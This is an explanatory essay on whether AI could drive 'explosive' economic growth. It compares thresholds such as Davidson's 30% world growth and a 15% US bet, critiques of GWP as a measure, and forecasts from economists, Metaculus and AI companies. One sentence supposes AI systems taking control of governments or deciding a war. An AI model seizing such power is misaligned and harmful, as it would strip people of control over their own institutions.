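For double-digit growth, Moll and Imas think five things would all have to happen:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
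- People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, instead of shifting to goods that still need human contact, messy work or scarce materials.
- Someone can afford to buy the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value created.
- AI automates research and makes technology itself advance explosively.

A list like this can make an outcome look less likely than it is, because the conditions aren't independent. AI good enough to automate research would also speed up automation elsewhere, and could invent things worth spending on. If each of the five conditions had an 80% chance, all of them would hold about a third of the time if they were independent, and more often if they were linked in this way. The condition about spending seems the hardest to meet, because even very rapid automation wouldn't meet it if people want more of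 whatever machines can't provide.

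## What the threshold measures and how others have changed it

In *Comments on GWP Growth*, Anton Korinek questioned whether GWP is the right thing to measure, which most people on both sides of the argument take for granted. Korinek, an economist, reviewed Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, and his first reaction was to ask "growth in what?"

### What GWP leaves out

GWP counts final goods, which are the things people consume and the things firms invest in to produce more for people later. A new server farm counts as investment. The electricity and maintenance an AI system uses are intermediate goods, which don't add to the total. If AI systems also bid up the price of energy, people could afford less of it, and Korinek thought real human output might even fall. One of his central scenarios was an AI take-off during which measured output more or less stagnates.

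He compared this to two islands that trade with each other. Humans live on one and sell oil to AIs on the other, where technology doubles every year. In return, the humans buy AI services, which are amazing but only a small part of what they consume. If these services are 4% of human spending and double in a year while everything else grows by 1%, human output grows by about 5% and AI output by nearly 100%. Anyone watching only the human figures would miss the boom.

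The analogy works less well if both islands belong to the same national accounts. An AI economy that kept growing would need more chips, power stations and data centres, which all count as investment. If companies doubled their stock of hardware every year, the growth would soon show up in GWP. The boom could stay out of GWP only if it came mostly from better software running on the same machines, or if statisticians failed to notice how much the machines had improved.

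The opposite mismatch seems at least as likely. Suppose consumption is three quarters of GWP and investment is the other quarter. If consumption grew by 3%, and investment grew by 111% because companies were building data centres, GWP would grow by 30%. That would count as explosive growth, even though many people might not feel any richer.

AI could also transform the world without much growth. AI systems might take control of governments or decide a war before they had much effect on output, and the war might reduce output. Anyone who treated 30% growth as the sign of transformative AI would then recognize it too late. Gross domestic product (GDP), the national counterpart of GWP, can also miss ordinary benefits. It falls slightly when a person gets free tax advice from a chatbot instead of paying an accountant. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues,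 2026) notes that the use of AI in household production lies largely outside GDP.

The main defence of a numerical threshold is that people can check it. They can look up whether output rose by 30%, but they could argue forever about whether AI had transformed the world. Erdil and Besiroglu tried to make the check more reliable by specifying that output be measured by statistical agencies that work under conditions at least as good as those in today's richest economies and take new products into account. Being easy to check is a good reason to use a number for claims about economic growth, but a poor reason to treat it as a test of how much AI matters.

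### Two meanings of "explosive"

Davidson used "explosive" in 2021 to describe a level of growth. Davidson and colleagues use it in their 2026 paper to describe super-exponential growth, and either can happen without the other.

Growth can accelerate for a long time without reaching 30%. If it started at 3% and the rate rose by 2% each year (to 3.06%, then 3.12%), it would be about 8% after 50 years and would take 116 years to reach 30%. In Jones and Tonetti's slow case, growth accelerates but is still only about 2.5% in 2060.

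Acceleration can also stop early. Korinek gives the example of living things, which stayed tiny for billions of years and then increased in size faster and faster up to the dinosaurs. Extrapolating that trend would predict animals tall enough by now to reach the moon, but the acceleration did not continue.

Growth can also stay above 30% without accelerating, as in one of Erdil and Besiroglu's models. Technology in this model never improves, but the economy can invest in digital workers as well as machines. Doubling both doubles output, so growth settles at a constant rate. If wear and tear is small enough to ignore, their equations imply that

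growth rate is proportional to s / c^0.7

where s is the share of output that the economy invests and c is the cost of an AI system that does one person's work. They put c at about $15,000, using the price of computing hardware and an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. At that cost, investing about 20% of output gives growth of 30% a year indefinitely. If the cost halved, growth would rise to about 49% and stay there.

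The two meanings coincide when output in a model actually becomes infinite. Otherwise, a finding that growth would be "explosive" in the 2026 sense doesn't establish when growth would reach 30%, or whether it would get there before something stopped the acceleration.

### Other versions of the threshold

Erdil and Besiroglu kept the 30% figure but measured growth against the highest GWP of any earlier year, so GWP has to exceed 130% of that peak. If a disaster cut GWP by a quarter and the world recovered fully the next year, output would grow by 33% in the recovery year. That growth is explosive on a literal reading of Davidson's headline definition, but not on theirs, because GWP would only have returned to its earlier peak. Their change seems a clear improvement, since the debate isn't about rebounds.

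Matt Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy, and Besiroglu used a lower figure and a longer period in *The Great Inflection?*, their 2023 debate. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average annual rate of the past century, lasting at least a decade. Clancy applied this to output per person and got 20%. Ten years at that rate would bring about 90 years' worth of ordinary progress, enough to go from covered wagons to rockets. Besiroglu also used a figure of about 20%, but he applied it to GWP, for which ten times the average rate would be 30%.

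Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% once AI automates the vast majority of tasks, and Clancy put it at 10 to 20%. Clancy added that most of his probability was on growth near the low end of the definition, so he would presumably give a decade of 30% annual growth a probability much lower than 10 to 20%.

Clancy and Besiroglu disagreed partly about how long automation would take. Clancy described a model in which machines take over 1% of research tasks each year and the displaced researchers move to the remaining tasks. If each task also takes 1% more work every year, because ideas get harder to find, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%. He thought this matched the 20th century, when automation continued but growth didn't speed up. Besiroglu replied that AI could automate many tasks at once, and that output could rise tenfold to a hundredfold even if a quarter of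 tasks could not be automated.

Whether that would be explosive depends on how long it takes. A hundredfold rise over 20 years is 26% a year, which is above the 20% threshold but below Davidson's 30%. The same rise over a century is less than 5% a year. A tenfold rise over 20 years is 12% a year, which is below both thresholds.

The newest version of the threshold is 15% for the United States, set in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). Under the terms of this bet for money, agreed in August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak. Ben Moll and Andrew Ho win otherwise. The peak is the highest quarterly figure from at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession wouldn't count.

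The two sides of the bet will use the official US series and count only humans in the population, even if statisticians one day include AI systems. MacAskill's side has staked $60,000 against the other side's $240,000, adjusted for inflation. The money is not held in escrow, so the bet relies on the losers to honor it.

At those odds the bet is fair if the chance of 15% growth is 20%. This is a price rather than a forecast. It suggests that MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen think the chance is above 20% and that Moll and Ho think it is below. The winners on the fast-growth side would also collect in a much richer country, where an extra dollar would probably matter less to them, so they may have wanted a probability well above 20% before betting. (MacAskill's winnings would go to charity.)

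The levels differ more than they may appear to, because growth compounds:

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Multiple after ten years | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 | Moll and Imas, as the start of double-digit growth |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 4.0 | *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 | Clancy and Besiroglu |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 | Davidson; Erdil and Besiroglu |

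Growth of 30% can also require much more automation than growth of 20%. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that in the default run of Epoch's GATE model, growth may exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks. Reaching 30% growth, which Epoch calls the strict bar for explosive growth, requires automating about 50 to 70% of tasks.

### National growth and world growth

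Moving the threshold from the world to one country makes it much easier to reach. If a country with a quarter of world output grows by 30% and the rest of the world by 3%, world growth is

0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 3% = 9.75%

or about 10%. For the world to reach 30% that year, the country would have to grow by 111%.

After seven years of 30% growth, the country would produce about 63% of world output, and world growth would be about 20%. If the rest of the world kept growing at 3%, world growth would approach 30% but never reach it. It could reach 30% only if the leading country grew faster than that or the boom spread to other countries.

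The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output. If it grew by 15% while the rest of the world grew by 3%, world growth would be 6%. MacAskill's side could therefore win the bet in a year when world growth was a fifth of Davidson's threshold.

### Forecasts compared with the threshold

Forecasters on the website Metaculus have answered several versions of the question, and their answers are inconsistent. *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) asks whether growth will reach 30% in any of the 15 years after such AI arrives. In October 2025, forecasters put the chance at 58%. On a related question, their median date for gross world product first exceeding 130% of its previous peak was January 2055, which implies a better than even chance of explosive growth this century.

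Forecasts on Metaculus' *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be*, which asks about the highest annual growth of the century, imply something quite different. In August 2026 the median was 11.3% and the upper quartile was 28.9%, which implies a chance of less than one in four that growth passes 30%. Different people may have answered the two questions, since 114 had forecast the date and only 52 the maximum, and the figures are ten months apart. Even so, they differ too much for either to be relied on heavily.

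The trend is also unclear. The median date for the 130% question on Metaculus was March 2051 in October 2024, and it moved almost four years later over the following year. Over the same period, the forecast chance of world output doubling within four years before 2050, which requires growth of about 19% a year, rose from 34% to 43%. Forecasters may have become more confident of very fast growth but less confident that it would reach 30% soon.

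Most published economic estimates are far below 30%. Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collects 14 estimates of how much AI would add to annual growth. Twelve are below 3 percentage points, and the lowest, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, is 0.07. The other two are 18 points, from a scenario by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AI automates everything within 20 years, and 30 points, from GATE. Even Erdil, GATE's lead author, said he didn't expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

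People in the AI industry expect more, though their figures are often below 30% as well. Moll and Imas quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the decade ahead. Amodei has given several lower figures. At Davos in January 2026, he thought growth of 5 to 10% was possible alongside 10% unemployment, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth*. Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* reports that an essay by Amodei treated sustained growth of 10 to 20% as plausible, and in February he suggested 10 to 15%.

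Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the remark. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100% a year, but the remark as they quote it gives no period for each doubling. Two doublings in a decade would require growth of only 15% a year. Musk's near-term forecast is more modest. He said AI could raise American growth to about 4% in 2027, as The News International reported in *Elon Musk’s 2027 AI forecast* (2026). The Federal Reserve's median projection was 2.4%.

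The most detailed numbers from an AI company are the three scenarios that Korinek and colleagues published through the Anthropic Institute in September 2026. They run to 2030:

| Scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | 32% higher |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP growth reaches 15% a year. Labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Korinek and colleagues say the scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI would be able to do and how widely people would use it. With the median answers as inputs, the model produced results close to the substantial scenario.

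Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, was less cautious at the annual meeting of the IMF and World Bank in October. He cited internal company models in which American output rises from $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030, according to The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026). That is about 10% a year over four years, close to the path of the extreme scenario. Clark called the figure "very outlandish" but said it followed from the technology continuing to improve. He had earlier said AI would spread through the economy more slowly than most people assume, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).

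Growth could exceed the 15% in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because their model includes no rapid progress in robotics, so AI speeds up cognitive work while physical tasks hold back both production and research. The model also leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, and it cannot produce the runaway acceleration that Korinek helped model in the 2026 paper with Davidson.
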